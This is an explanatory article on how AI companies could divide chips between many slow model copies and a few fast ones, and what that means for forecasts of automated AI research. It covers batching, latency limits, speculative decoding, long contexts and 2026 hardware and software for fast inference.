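# Serial speed versus parallel copies in forecasts of automated AI research

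## What copies, speed and total output mean

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. Forecasts of how quickly AI would advance if machines did most or all of this work depend partly on assumptions about how many AI researchers a company could run at once and how fast each one could work. Both require chips, and chips used to make the researchers faster can't also be used to run more of them.

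The term "automated AI research" covers a wide range of automation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a Georgetown University workshop, applies it to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and uses "full automation" for cases where AI systems drive the whole process. Companies in late 2026 are somewhere in between. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Most forecasts concern more capable systems that could do the job of any remote research worker at a leading AI company, the threshold used in Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

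Takeoff is the period in which AI capabilities rise from roughly human level to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about when it begins and how long it would last. Tom Davidson measured it from the point when AI could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to the point when AI could do all of them. He expected that to take about three years, according to an account a reader quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023). He and Daniel Eth later examined a faster scenario, in which AI systems keep improving AI software while the stock of chips stays constant. That scenario depends heavily on how much research a company can do with the chips it already has.

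### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It produces them in order because each token depends on all the tokens before it, so running a second stream of text alongside the first does not make the first finish sooner. But a trained model is a file of numbers, and a company can run that file as many times at once as its chips allow. Each running instance, producing its own stream of text, is called a copy.

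The number of tokens per second that one copy produces is its serial speed. The tokens per second that the whole fleet produces is its throughput. If all the copies run at the same speed, then

throughput = number of copies × serial speed.

A fleet with a throughput of 5 million tokens per second could be 100,000 copies running at 50 tokens per second or 10,000 copies running at 500. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each copy has to keep in view. If that throughput held with each copy running at 100 tokens per second, it would amount to between 5 million and 200 million copies writing at once.

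Throughput falls when a company runs its copies faster. Faster copies use the hardware less efficiently, so ten times the speed leaves fewer than a tenth as many copies. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt imagines 1.8 million copies working at five times human speed, and proposes that a company can give up a factor of k in throughput to gain a factor of k² in speed. With k at 5, he says the same chips could run 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed, each doing a year's work in three days. But by his rule, a fifth of the throughput at 25 times the original speed leaves only one copy in 125, or 14,400. Those copies would take about 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work.

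AI researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas, for example by training a model with a new method. *Compute Forecast* (2025), Romeo Dean's supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates these two uses separately. It forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Dean doesn't let the first share grow, because the company would then have plenty of researchers but too few chips for their experiments. Real companies face the same limit to some degree, and OpenAI names computing power as a constraint that may become more important as others ease.

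### Why the division matters

Suppose a company could run either a million AI researchers at human speed or ten thousand at a hundred times human speed. Either workforce would do a million researcher-months of work in a calendar month, but each fast researcher would do a hundred months of it, or a little over eight years. If a project would take one person five years and each step depends on the one before, a fast researcher could finish it within the month, while the slow workforce would get only as far as one person could in that time. The slow workforce has the advantage that it can pursue a million leads at once, if that many are worth pursuing.

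A forecaster who reports only the total hours leaves out how they are split between copies and speed. In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked five current and former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Together, those copies would do 900 times as much thinking. So would 900 copies at ordinary speed, but there is no reason to assume the five would have answered the same way about them. Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that even where extra researchers no longer help, extra serial speed for the existing ones must be worth something, though he counts this among the scenario's armchair arguments.

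In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between speed and collective superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. He thought collective intelligence works best on problems that people can break into parts, work on in parallel and check separately. The million slow researchers come close to his collective kind. The ten thousand fast ones combine both kinds, since they are fast and still numerous.

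### From tokens to human speed

To say that a copy works at a hundred times human speed, a forecaster needs a human speed in tokens per second, but people do not produce tokens when they think. Steinhardt used words per minute as a substitute. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300 and can follow speech at about 400. In a study of inner speech, the rate for silent thought was 380. Because most of these figures are close together, he chose 380, or about 500 tokens a minute at four tokens to every three words. However, people think in flashes of words rather than in sentences, and when the study's researcher wrote the flashes out in full, the rate came to about 4,200 words a minute.

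Other forecasters assumed different speeds for human thought. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed 100 tokens a minute in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) and called it a rough estimate. Dean assumed about ten words a second. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) instead looks at how many tokens a model uses on software tasks that take a person an hour. The tasks come from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do unaided. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on these tasks.

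The choice makes an enormous difference. Here is the same copy, producing 100 tokens per second, under each assumption:

| Yardstick | Human speed, tokens per second | Speed of the copy relative to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner) | 1.7 | 60× |
| Inner speech, 380 words a minute (Steinhardt) | 8.3 | 12× |
| Ten words a second (Dean) | 13 | 7.5× |
| Inner speech written out in full (Steinhardt) | 93 | 1.1× |
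| GPT-5's tokens per hour of human work (Epoch AI) | 28 to 280 | 0.4× to 3.6× |

The last row is probably the most relevant to research, where it matters how soon the work is done. The figure is low mainly because models of this kind write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and generating those tokens takes time. This row is also the most likely to go out of date, since GPT-5 came out in 2025 and newer models may need more or fewer tokens for the same task. The ratio also varies with the kind of work. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need by the inner-speech measure. Epoch AI researchers estimated how many human workers would match GPT-5's daily output, and got 80 million using inner speech and 2.4 to 24 million using the METR tasks. They settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

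Total output also depends on working hours. A person who thinks at 500 tokens a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. A copy that runs nonstop at 100 tokens per second is only 12 times as fast, but it produces 8.6 million tokens in a day, or 36 human workdays' worth. A reader who sees a figure for "human equivalents" therefore has to check whether it already includes the threefold gain from working day and night, and whether it measures speed at all. OpenAI reports that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one workday. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Because this figure measures running time, it would go down if the agents became twice as fast and did the same tasks.

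Copies also spend time waiting. An AI agent spends much of its time running tests, searching files, starting training jobs and reading the results. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* reports data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, in which 46% of the responses from one family of leading models ended with a request to a tool. That figure doesn't measure how long the agents waited. If an agent needs an hour for a task and spends half of it waiting for tests to finish, a tenfold increase in serial speed shortens the hour only to 33 minutes. Some of the waiting is for people. More than half of the tasks of four to eight human hours that OpenAI's agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention. While one copy waits, the chips can serve others, so a company can keep more copies open than its throughput alone would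 suggest.

### How fast a copy could think

The clock speed of a chip is not a measure of how fast an AI running on it thinks, as Ege Erdil explains in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). An older argument holds that an AI should think millions of times faster than a person, because neurons typically fire between one and a hundred times a second while a modern AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second. But a chip does nothing useful in one tick, and even a read from its nearest memory takes about 30. On Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip of the time, the smallest possible matrix multiplication (the basic operation of a neural network) took about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to make good use of the chip took about 100. A large language model performs at least 200 of these larger multiplications one after another for every token, which makes 20 milliseconds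 per token, or 50 tokens per second. The chip can serve many copies in those 20 milliseconds, but no copy gets its next token any sooner.

The figure of 50 is dated, because it depended on the chip and on the aim of keeping it busy. But the argument about clocks doesn't depend on it, since even a copy thirty times faster would be far less than a million times as fast as a person.

Erdil also made a stronger claim, that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. Estimates of the brain's computing power come to about 10^15 operations per second, close to that of a single Nvidia H100 chip. A model needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token, so a brain's worth of computation could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He recommended comparing total computation instead of speed. Commenters objected that 50 tokens per second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, far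 more than any programmer writes. The reply in the thread was that speed means little without quality, because GPT-4 produced tokens more slowly than its predecessor GPT-3.5 but still finished a hard problem first. That seems right, but total computation is the same for a million slow researchers as for ten thousand fast ones that use the chips equally well, so it does not distinguish between them.

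In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern Branwen asks how fast a copy could run if somebody spent heavily on making it fast. He starts from a demonstration in which Cerebras chips ran a mid-sized model, Meta's Llama 70B, at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a task in about a second and a half. Engineers could go further by compressing the model's reasoning, merging or removing some of its layers, running the chips at higher clock rates with better cooling, or building a finished model's weights permanently into a chip. He would not be surprised if all of these together cut the task to ten milliseconds. AI systems might therefore end up much faster than people without being much more intelligent, and he thinks that people who worry about AI should take this seriously.

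His estimate of ten milliseconds is a guess, and several of his shortcuts produce a smaller model, which may be a worse one. His examples of speed standing in for intelligence are also somewhat unusual, because in each the faster party wins outright. A trading firm that is a nanosecond ahead takes most of the trades, and a robot hand with a fast enough camera wins every game of rock-paper-scissors. An AI researcher has no such opponent, and its gain from speed depends on how much of its work has to happen in sequence.

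A company that automates its research has a fixed stock of chips and one trained model. It uses some of the chips for experiments, and on the rest it can run many slow copies of the model, a few fast ones, or something in between. It needs to know which arrangement produces the most research per month.

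## How the same chips run many slow copies or a few fast ones

To produce a token, a chip reads the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from its memory and multiplies them by numbers that represent the text so far. For a single copy, the reading takes far longer than the multiplying. But all copies of a model use the same weights, so the chip can read some weights once and apply them to hundreds of copies before reading more. Engineers call this batching, and the number of copies that share each read is the batch size.

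Jacob Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022) estimates how long Nvidia's A100 chip would take to run a network of 16 matrices that fill half a gigabyte of memory. With one copy, the chip spends 330 microseconds reading from memory and 1.6 microseconds calculating, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. With 256 copies, reading takes 350 microseconds and calculating takes 400. Each copy waits about a fifth longer for its result, but the chip does 256 times as much work.

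In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) includes this effect in a model of what it costs to run copies at any given speed. The model starts with a single chip and adds complications one at a time.

### One chip

The one-chip version needs five quantities:

- N, the number of parameters (weights) in the model
- p, the number of bytes each parameter takes up
- B, the chip's memory bandwidth, meaning the bytes it can read per second
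- C, the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second
- b, the batch size

Reading all the weights takes pN/B seconds, however many copies share the read. The arithmetic takes two operations per parameter for each copy, a multiplication and an addition, which comes to 2Nb/C seconds. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per token = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C )

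In that time the chip produces one token for each of the b copies. Dividing by b gives the chip time that each token costs:

chip-seconds per token = max( pN/(bB) , 2N/C )

Up to a point, adding copies to the batch makes tokens cheaper without slowing any copy down. That point is the critical batch size, at which reading and arithmetic take equally long:

b* = pC/(2B)

Suppose an Nvidia H100 runs a model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. The H100 is a 2022 chip and newer ones are faster, but the mechanism is the same. The chip reads memory at 3.3 terabytes per second, so it needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights, and no copy can run faster than about 206 tokens per second. The chip does 10^15 operations per second, which gives a critical batch of about 300. At that size, each token takes 16 microseconds of chip time. One copy running alone would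 go no faster, and each of its tokens would take 300 times as much chip time. With 600 copies, each would run at half speed, and each token would take as much chip time as with 300. So a company with a single chip has no real choice between copies and speed, and should run about 300 copies if it has work for them.

The critical batch, b*, does not depend on the size of the model. Reiner Pope, the chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, does the same calculation in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* and also gets about 300. He says the figure has stayed fairly stable across Nvidia's last few generations because arithmetic and memory bandwidth have grown together. The critical batch is larger for mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only some of them for each token. The chip still has to read nearly all the weights for a big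 batch, so more copies must share each read. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters for each token, which multiplies the critical batch by about 19, to more than 5,000.

Slowing each copy down also stops being useful past a certain point. Pope compares a batch to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds or so, whether or not it is full, which is roughly how long a chip takes to read its entire memory once. A slower schedule would give the chip time to read the same weights twice, which achieves nothing. He therefore expects little saving from a "slow mode" for customers who don't mind waiting, because by then so many copies share each reading of the weights that the remaining work is what the chip must do separately for each copy. On an H100, reading the full 80 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds, which works out to about 41 tokens per second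 for each copy.

### Adding chips

A copy can go faster than 206 tokens per second only if several chips share the reading. In tensor parallelism, engineers cut each of the model's matrices into pieces and give every chip one piece to read and multiply. Eleven chips can read the 8-billion-parameter model in an eleventh of the time, but they have to combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start. A standard language model has four such steps per layer. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so its chips must exchange results 128 times for every token.

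An exchange takes time even when the chips have almost nothing to send. Erdil assumes that a message needs about one microsecond to hop from one chip to the next. If R chips pass their results around a ring, they need 2(R − 1) hops, one lap to add up the partial results and another to distribute the totals. It is most efficient to cut the matrices along both rows and columns, and then only about √n of the n chips take part in any one exchange. The delay still grows as the company adds chips. With the batch at its critical size, the time per token becomes

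time per token = 2Lrh(√n − 1) + pN/(nB)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and h the time for one hop. More chips shrink the reading term on the right and enlarge the delay term on the left. Past a certain number, another chip makes every copy slower, so on given hardware there is a top speed that no amount of money can buy a way past. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of chips and the shortest possible time:

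n* = ( pN / (BLrh) )^(2/3)

shortest time per token = 3 (Lrh)^(2/3) (pN/B)^(1/3) − 2Lrh

For H100 chips, Erdil gets these top speeds:

| Model | Chips needed | Fastest speed of one copy, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM 540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (from an outside account of its design) | 173 | 56 |

In 2024, companies selling access to the two Llama models on Nvidia chips reached about 400 and 150 tokens per second. These speeds fall short of the formula's maximum by about as much as one would expect, since the companies had no reason to aim for the maximum and the formula leaves out several sources of delay.

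Under this formula, doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about a fifth, because bandwidth enters as a cube root, while halving the hop delay shortens it by more than a third. Groq's chips provide a rough check. They have about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth, which implies a speedup of about 2.9 times, other things equal. Erdil found that Groq's service ran two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia hardware.

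Suppose a company has eleven H100s and wants to run Llama 3 8B. It can run the chips separately with 300 copies on each, which gives 3,300 copies at 206 tokens per second each, or about 680,000 tokens per second in total. Or it can join the chips into one group that serves 300 copies at 966 tokens per second each, or about 290,000 in total. The copies in the joined group run 4.7 times as fast, but there are one eleventh as many, so the company gets about 43% as many tokens per second.

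That is a surprisingly small increase in cost for nearly five times the speed. In what Erdil calls a toy model, a token at the highest speed never costs more than about three times the minimum. At that speed, the chips spend about two thirds of their time exchanging results and one third reading. Only the reading is useful work, so each token costs about three times as much. For Llama 3 8B the cost multiple is only about 2.4, because the group of chips is small and the ring is short.

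### Steinhardt's rule and where it fails

Steinhardt reached a much more optimistic result in a 2022 post, where he argued that a company could quadruple the speed of its copies each time it doubled the cost per token. His 2023 forecast relies on the same rule. When a commenter asked why he had studied the question, he replied that if AI systems do research and development, it matters how quickly they do it.

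Suppose each chip multiplies an m × m block of weights by a batch of b vectors, one for each copy. The amount of arithmetic grows with m²b, while the amount of data the chip has to move grows with m² and mb. If engineers halve both m and b, the arithmetic falls to an eighth but the data falls only to a quarter. If the chip was previously doing arithmetic and moving data at full capacity, data movement now limits its speed, so the block takes a quarter of the time and the arithmetic units are idle for half of it. Each block holds a quarter as many weights, so the group of chips running the model must be four times as large, and it serves half as many copies. The copies run four times as fast, and each token takes twice as much chip time. The same argument applies to further halvings, so in general, making copies k² times as fast takes k times as much chip time per token.

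But the argument counts only the volume of data and leaves out the delay in starting each transfer. Steinhardt noted that delays of a microsecond or two would eventually stop the scaling, but he set them aside. They were already large on the hardware of the time. He estimated that one matrix multiplication on a cluster of A100s would take four to five microseconds in practice, including about 1.5 of delay. Dividing the work more finely can shrink only the other three or so. On those figures, even an unlimited budget could make the copies only about three times as fast, and the fivefold increase in cost that brings a 25-fold speedup in his forecast would bring less than a threefold one.

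Steinhardt's starting speed was also too high. He estimated that a forward pass (the computation for one token) of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 160 multiplications in a row, would take 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1,400 tokens per second. Erdil's top speed for Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size, is a sixth of that, even on a newer chip. The rule also fails sooner in Erdil's model, because the delay grows with the number of chips and each step of Steinhardt's scheme quadruples the number of chips in the group.

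### Why speed costs more than the toy model implies

Erdil considers the threefold cost unrealistic because it assumes that the network between the chips has unlimited bandwidth, so that a message takes the same time whatever its size. In reality, each exchange carries a set of numbers for every copy in the batch. Erdil calculates that for a batch of 100 per chip and a model 10,000 numbers wide, sending them adds about 16 microseconds to each exchange on a machine with eight H100s, compared with one microsecond for a hop in the toy model.

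The time chips spend sending messages to each other grows with the batch, so the copies can't share it as they share the time spent reading weights. A company that wants very fast copies has to shorten the messages by cutting the batch below its critical size. Fewer copies then share each read, so the cost per token climbs steeply. The possible arrangements form a curve, from large batches of slow copies to a single copy using a whole group of chips. This curve is called the latency–throughput frontier, and it shows the best attainable combinations of serial speed and throughput for a given model and hardware.

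Erdil's full model also uses more realistic delays. On Nvidia hardware, starting an exchange takes about 6.8 microseconds, and launching the calculation that follows takes about 4 more. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and needs 320 exchanges per token, so these delays add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token, which alone would cap a copy at about 290 tokens per second. With the weights compressed to 8 bits, the full model gives a top speed of 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s. It gives 132 for the A100, one generation older, and 105 for the V100 before that, so two generations of chips raised the top speed by less than half.

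The top speed of a single copy depends mostly on these delays, and a model that assumes shorter ones gives a much higher ceiling. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, assumes that up to 128 chips can complete an exchange in 1.5 microseconds. It calculates that one copy of Llama 3.1 405B could then run at 86 tokens per second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. Erdil's full model gives the same LLM a maximum of 122 tokens per second, on 48 chips, even with speculative decoding, a technique that speeds copies up. In the Nvidia study, sixteen times as many chips still make the copy only nine times as fast, and synchronization takes about two fifths of the time per token on 128 chips. The study concludes that delays have to be around a microsecond, or faster memory goes to waste.

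Two studies from August 2026 suggest that newer hardware hasn't overcome the problem. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs*, calculate that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has enough memory bandwidth to run one copy of the Chinese model GLM-5 at about 3,000 tokens per second. Actual servers are far slower, and Shan and colleagues attribute the gap to the time chips spend launching and synchronizing thousands of small programs. They add that memory bandwidth rises two- or threefold with each generation of chips, while memory latency has not improved at all. *FLINT* (2026) breaks down the time per token for large models spread over the fewest chips that can hold them. With one to four copies running, communication and synchronization take 52% to 85% of the time, and arithmetic takes less than 2%.

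The tradeoff between each copy's speed and total output is steepest near the maximum speed. In the Nvidia study, a group of 128 chips can run a single copy of Llama 3 70B at 2,059 tokens per second. At 1,913 tokens per second, about 7% slower, the same chips can serve many more copies at once and produce nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same power, so few buyers would pay for the extra speed.

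Further down the curve, extra speed takes much less additional chip time. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements from real systems at Google. On 64 of Google's own chips, the company's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model took 94 milliseconds per token with a batch of 512 copies and 28 milliseconds with a batch of 64. The large batch used 33% of the chips' arithmetic capacity and the small one 14%, so the copies in the small batch ran 3.3 times as fast but took about 2.4 times as much chip time per token. With the 62-billion-parameter version, a sevenfold increase in speed took about 4.6 times as much chip time per token. The fast runs also used compressed weights, which makes their results look slightly better. The chips and model are old, but the measurements support the general shape of Erdil's curve, in which chip time per token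 rises less than proportionally for a moderate increase in speed and very sharply near the speed limit.

### Guessing ahead

Everything so far assumes that the model does one full pass for every token. Speculative decoding avoids this. A language model has to write its tokens in order, but it can check several proposed tokens at once. A small, fast draft model therefore proposes the next few tokens, and the large model computes in a single pass how likely it would have been to write each one. The system accepts each token with a probability equal to the large model's probability for it divided by the draft model's, or with certainty if the ratio is above one. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from an adjusted version of the large model's distribution. In theory, the output has exactly the distribution that the large model would have produced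 alone.

If the chance of accepting each token is a, and the draft has d tokens, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − a^d) / (1 − a) tokens.

With an acceptance rate of 80% and five drafted tokens, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass. If the draft model is ten times as fast as the large one, a round of drafting and checking takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary pass, so the copy runs about 2.2 times as fast. Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. He calculated that, at the same cost per token, speculative decoding would make Llama 3 70B 66% faster and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast.

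Later tests indicate that the gain depends heavily on batch size. Speculative decoding does extra arithmetic to save memory reads. When the batch is small, the arithmetic units are mostly idle, so the extra work adds little time. When the batch is large, they are already busy, and every wrong guess takes capacity from other copies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several versions of the technique on H100 chips with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. One version, EAGLE, attaches a small prediction layer to the large model instead of using a separate draft model. On a set of mathematics problems, it raised the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of 1.73 with a single copy and 1.21 with 128. Checking by the large model took up most of the time, and they estimated that a system that picked the best drafting method at every point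 could reach a factor of 4.9.

AI coding agents may lose the benefit even sooner. In tests reported in *AgentSpec* (2026), the newer EAGLE-3 made a coding agent's model more than 2.5 times as fast at a batch size of 1, but speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding once the batch exceeded 32. The benefit also shrinks as a service gets busier. In the simple model in Kong's *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026), more requests per second lead to larger batches, which leave less spare arithmetic capacity. Erdil treated the overhead of drafting as negligible, which seems about right for small batches but too generous for large ones. Speculative decoding therefore helps a lot when a company uses its chips to run a few fast copies, but little when it runs a great many slow ones.

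### Bigger models run slower

Better models are often bigger, and bigger models have lower top speeds. By Erdil's formula, a large model's shortest time per token grows roughly with the cube root of its parameter count, multiplied by its layer count to the power of two thirds. Designers usually add layers roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the parameter count. The shortest time per token therefore grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so a model four times the size has about half the top speed.

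Pope and colleagues had already noticed this relationship in their PaLM measurements. Erdil reads their best times as 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for the 8-, 62- and 540-billion-parameter models. The largest model is 67 times the size of the smallest, so the square-root rule predicts that it should be 8.2 times as slow, and it was 8 times as slow. Erdil warns against making too much of the match, because his formula ignores several effects that should slow large models down further, and these seem to roughly cancel out in practice. His own table departs from the rule somewhat. Llama 3 70B is about nine times the size of Llama 3 8B, so its top speed should be a third as high, but it is only a quarter as high because it has 80 layers, while the rule implies about 55.

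The rule applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception when the chips run only a few fast copies. If such a model uses an eighth of its experts for each token, the chips read only about an eighth of the expert weights for a copy running alone. With 32 copies choosing their experts independently, the chips have to read nearly all of them. Small batches therefore save some reading, which partly makes up for having fewer copies to share each read. Doubling the size of a dense model doubles the arithmetic per token, so the same chips produce half as many tokens, and the top speed of a copy also falls by about 30%.

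### Long contexts

As a model works through a text, it keeps a KV cache, which holds a set of numbers for every token it has seen. It has to read the whole cache each time it writes another token. Each copy is working on a different text, so the copies in a batch can't share these reads, and once the caches are larger than the model's weights, making the batch larger adds very little throughput.

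Erdil calculates these memory demands for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, at a context of 100,000 tokens. Each copy's cache holds about 360 kilobytes per token of context, so generating each new token requires reading 36 gigabytes. The weights take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than seven copies in the batch, the chips spend more time reading caches than reading weights. On an H100, reading the cache takes about 11 milliseconds of chip time per token at any batch size, while multiplying by the weights takes about a quarter of a millisecond. The caches also fill up memory. Davies and colleagues calculate that 32 copies of Llama 3.1 405B, each with a context of 64,000 tokens, need 504 gigabytes for their caches, more than the model itself takes up.

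Model designers have found ways to read less cache for each token. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth of Mistral's figure, but does more arithmetic as a result. Other models read only part of the cache for each token, a method called sparse attention. Pope considers this a big improvement, but says a model gives worse answers if it looks at too little of its context. He notes that context lengths have hovered between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens for the last year or two, which he takes as a sign that memory bandwidth makes longer ones too expensive.

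Automated AI researchers would probably work with long contexts most of the time, since they have code, logs and earlier results to refer to. Shan and colleagues built a benchmark from recorded sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and its median request is 140,000 tokens long.

Running one fast copy instead of many slow ones sacrifices much less total output when contexts are long. In the Nvidia study's model, 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B with contexts of 4,000 tokens can serve about 12,000 copies at 28 tokens per second each, for a total of 337,000 tokens per second. The same chips can instead run one copy at 776 tokens per second, which cuts the total by a factor of more than 400. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the single copy still runs at 743 tokens per second, but the chips can produce at most 16,000 in total, from about 380 copies at 42 each, so switching to the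 single copy cuts the total by a factor of about 22. The calculation assumes idealized hardware, and part of the drop in maximum output comes from caches that no longer fit in memory. Still, for research agents, extra speed probably reduces total output by a smaller factor than calculations with short texts suggest.

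## What extra speed costs in 2026

Extra speed is cheap at the slow end of the latency–throughput frontier and extremely expensive at the fast end. To compare prices across models, chips and companies, it helps to turn each one into a speed-cost exponent, γ. If making copies s times as fast multiplies the cost per token by s^γ, then

γ = ln(cost multiple) / ln(speed multiple)

Speed doesn't affect the cost per token if γ is 0, but if γ is 1, doubling the speed doubles that cost. A company with a fixed stock of chips then gets half as many tokens, and because each copy produces them twice as fast, it can run only a quarter as many copies. In general, running each copy s times as fast means the company can run 1/s^(1+γ) as many copies.

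Steinhardt's rule, under which doubling the cost quadruples the speed, corresponds to a γ of 0.5. Google's 2022 measurements of its PaLM models give a γ of about 0.7 for the larger model and 0.8 for the smaller one. In the Nvidia study's calculations for 128 chips, γ is more than 40 over roughly the last 7% of speed before the maximum. A value of γ therefore describes only the part of the frontier between two particular speeds, and applying it elsewhere is risky.

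### Measurements on current chips

The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that tests popular models on many kinds of chips and serving software. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues describe, raising the speed of each copy from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's throughput by a factor of roughly 30, which implies a γ of about 1.4. A company that sped up its whole fleet this way could run about 1/300 as many copies.

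Only the ratio of the throughput figures is safe to use, because the figures may include input tokens as well as output tokens. The ratio is unaffected if the mix of input and output tokens is the same at both speeds.

The InferenceX exponent is about twice the one from Google's tests, probably because the two cover different parts of the curve. Google's tests went from about 11 to 36 tokens per second, which is slow by current standards. The InferenceX range is much wider and ends much closer to the hardware's top speed, so its average includes some very expensive speed increases.

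### Ways to run faster

The simplest way to speed up each copy is to shrink the batch, which requires no new hardware. But when the batch holds only a few copies, the chips spend much of their time launching and synchronizing small programs, each of which also writes its intermediate results to the chip's main memory.

A serving engine called TileRT is designed to eliminate this overhead. It compiles the whole model in advance into one program, which stays on the chip while the model generates text. Within that program, some groups of threads fetch data while others calculate or exchange results with other chips, so these steps overlap. Intermediate results stay in the chip's small, fast memories. Whole chips can also specialize. When TileRT runs the Chinese model GLM-5.1 on an eight-chip server, one chip works out which parts of the context the model should look at, and the other seven calculate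 attention.

On a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, TileRT ran GLM-5.1 at 494 tokens per second on short texts. The best conventional system reached 256, even though its weights were compressed to 4 bits and TileRT's to 8. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, TileRT reached 340 and the best conventional system 181. The server's memory is fast enough to read 8-bit weights for about 1,500 tokens per second, roughly three times TileRT's speed on short texts.

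Each TileRT server handles one request at a time, so all eight chips work for a single copy. Ordinary servers running vLLM read the prompts beforehand, many at once. In the test with 8,000-token prompts, a newer Nvidia system running twelve copies at 154 tokens per second did about 1.5 times as much work per chip. TileRT was 2.2 times as fast, which would make γ only about 0.5. This is not a clean measurement because the two systems used different chips and different compression. But Shan and colleagues find that TileRT can be up to twice as fast as conventional engines at the same cost per output token. Better software can evidently move the whole frontier, so a γ measured on last year's software may be too high.

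Engineers have to build a separate TileRT program for each model architecture, and a change to the attention mechanism can make much of that program useless. This is a drawback for a company that often changes its models. In August 2026 the public version supported only a few models, and GLM-5.1 was already a generation behind. AI coding agents speed up the tuning, but according to Shan and colleagues, new kinds of optimization still need expert judgment. The Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai nevertheless sell fast versions of their models that run on TileRT.

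Other companies build special chips for speed. An ordinary AI chip keeps the model's weights in separate memory beside the processor, while Cerebras and Groq rely on memory in the processor itself, which is far faster but holds much less. Cerebras makes its WSE-3 chip from an entire silicon wafer. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026), the WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, about half the memory of Nvidia's H100, and reads it at 21 petabytes per second, about 6,000 times the H100's bandwidth. Groq's compiler schedules the chip's operations in advance, which avoids much of the delay of scheduling them as the model runs. SambaNova spreads a model's operations across a reconfigurable chip and combines on-chip memory with two slower kinds.

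OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that Cerebras chips run the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times the standard speed. That puts the standard speed at about 54 tokens per second.

The main weakness of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips is their limited memory. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 17 wafers before counting any cache. An agent with a context of 140,000 tokens would need almost 10 gigabytes of cache even with compression as strong as DeepSeek-V3's, so a whole wafer could hold the caches of only four such agents. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks Cerebras chips stop making sense once a model or its cache outgrows the on-chip memory, because whole-wafer chips are hard to manufacture and therefore expensive. OpenAI's use of them for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the limit is not absolute, although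 OpenAI started with a small group of customers and promised wider access as capacity grew.

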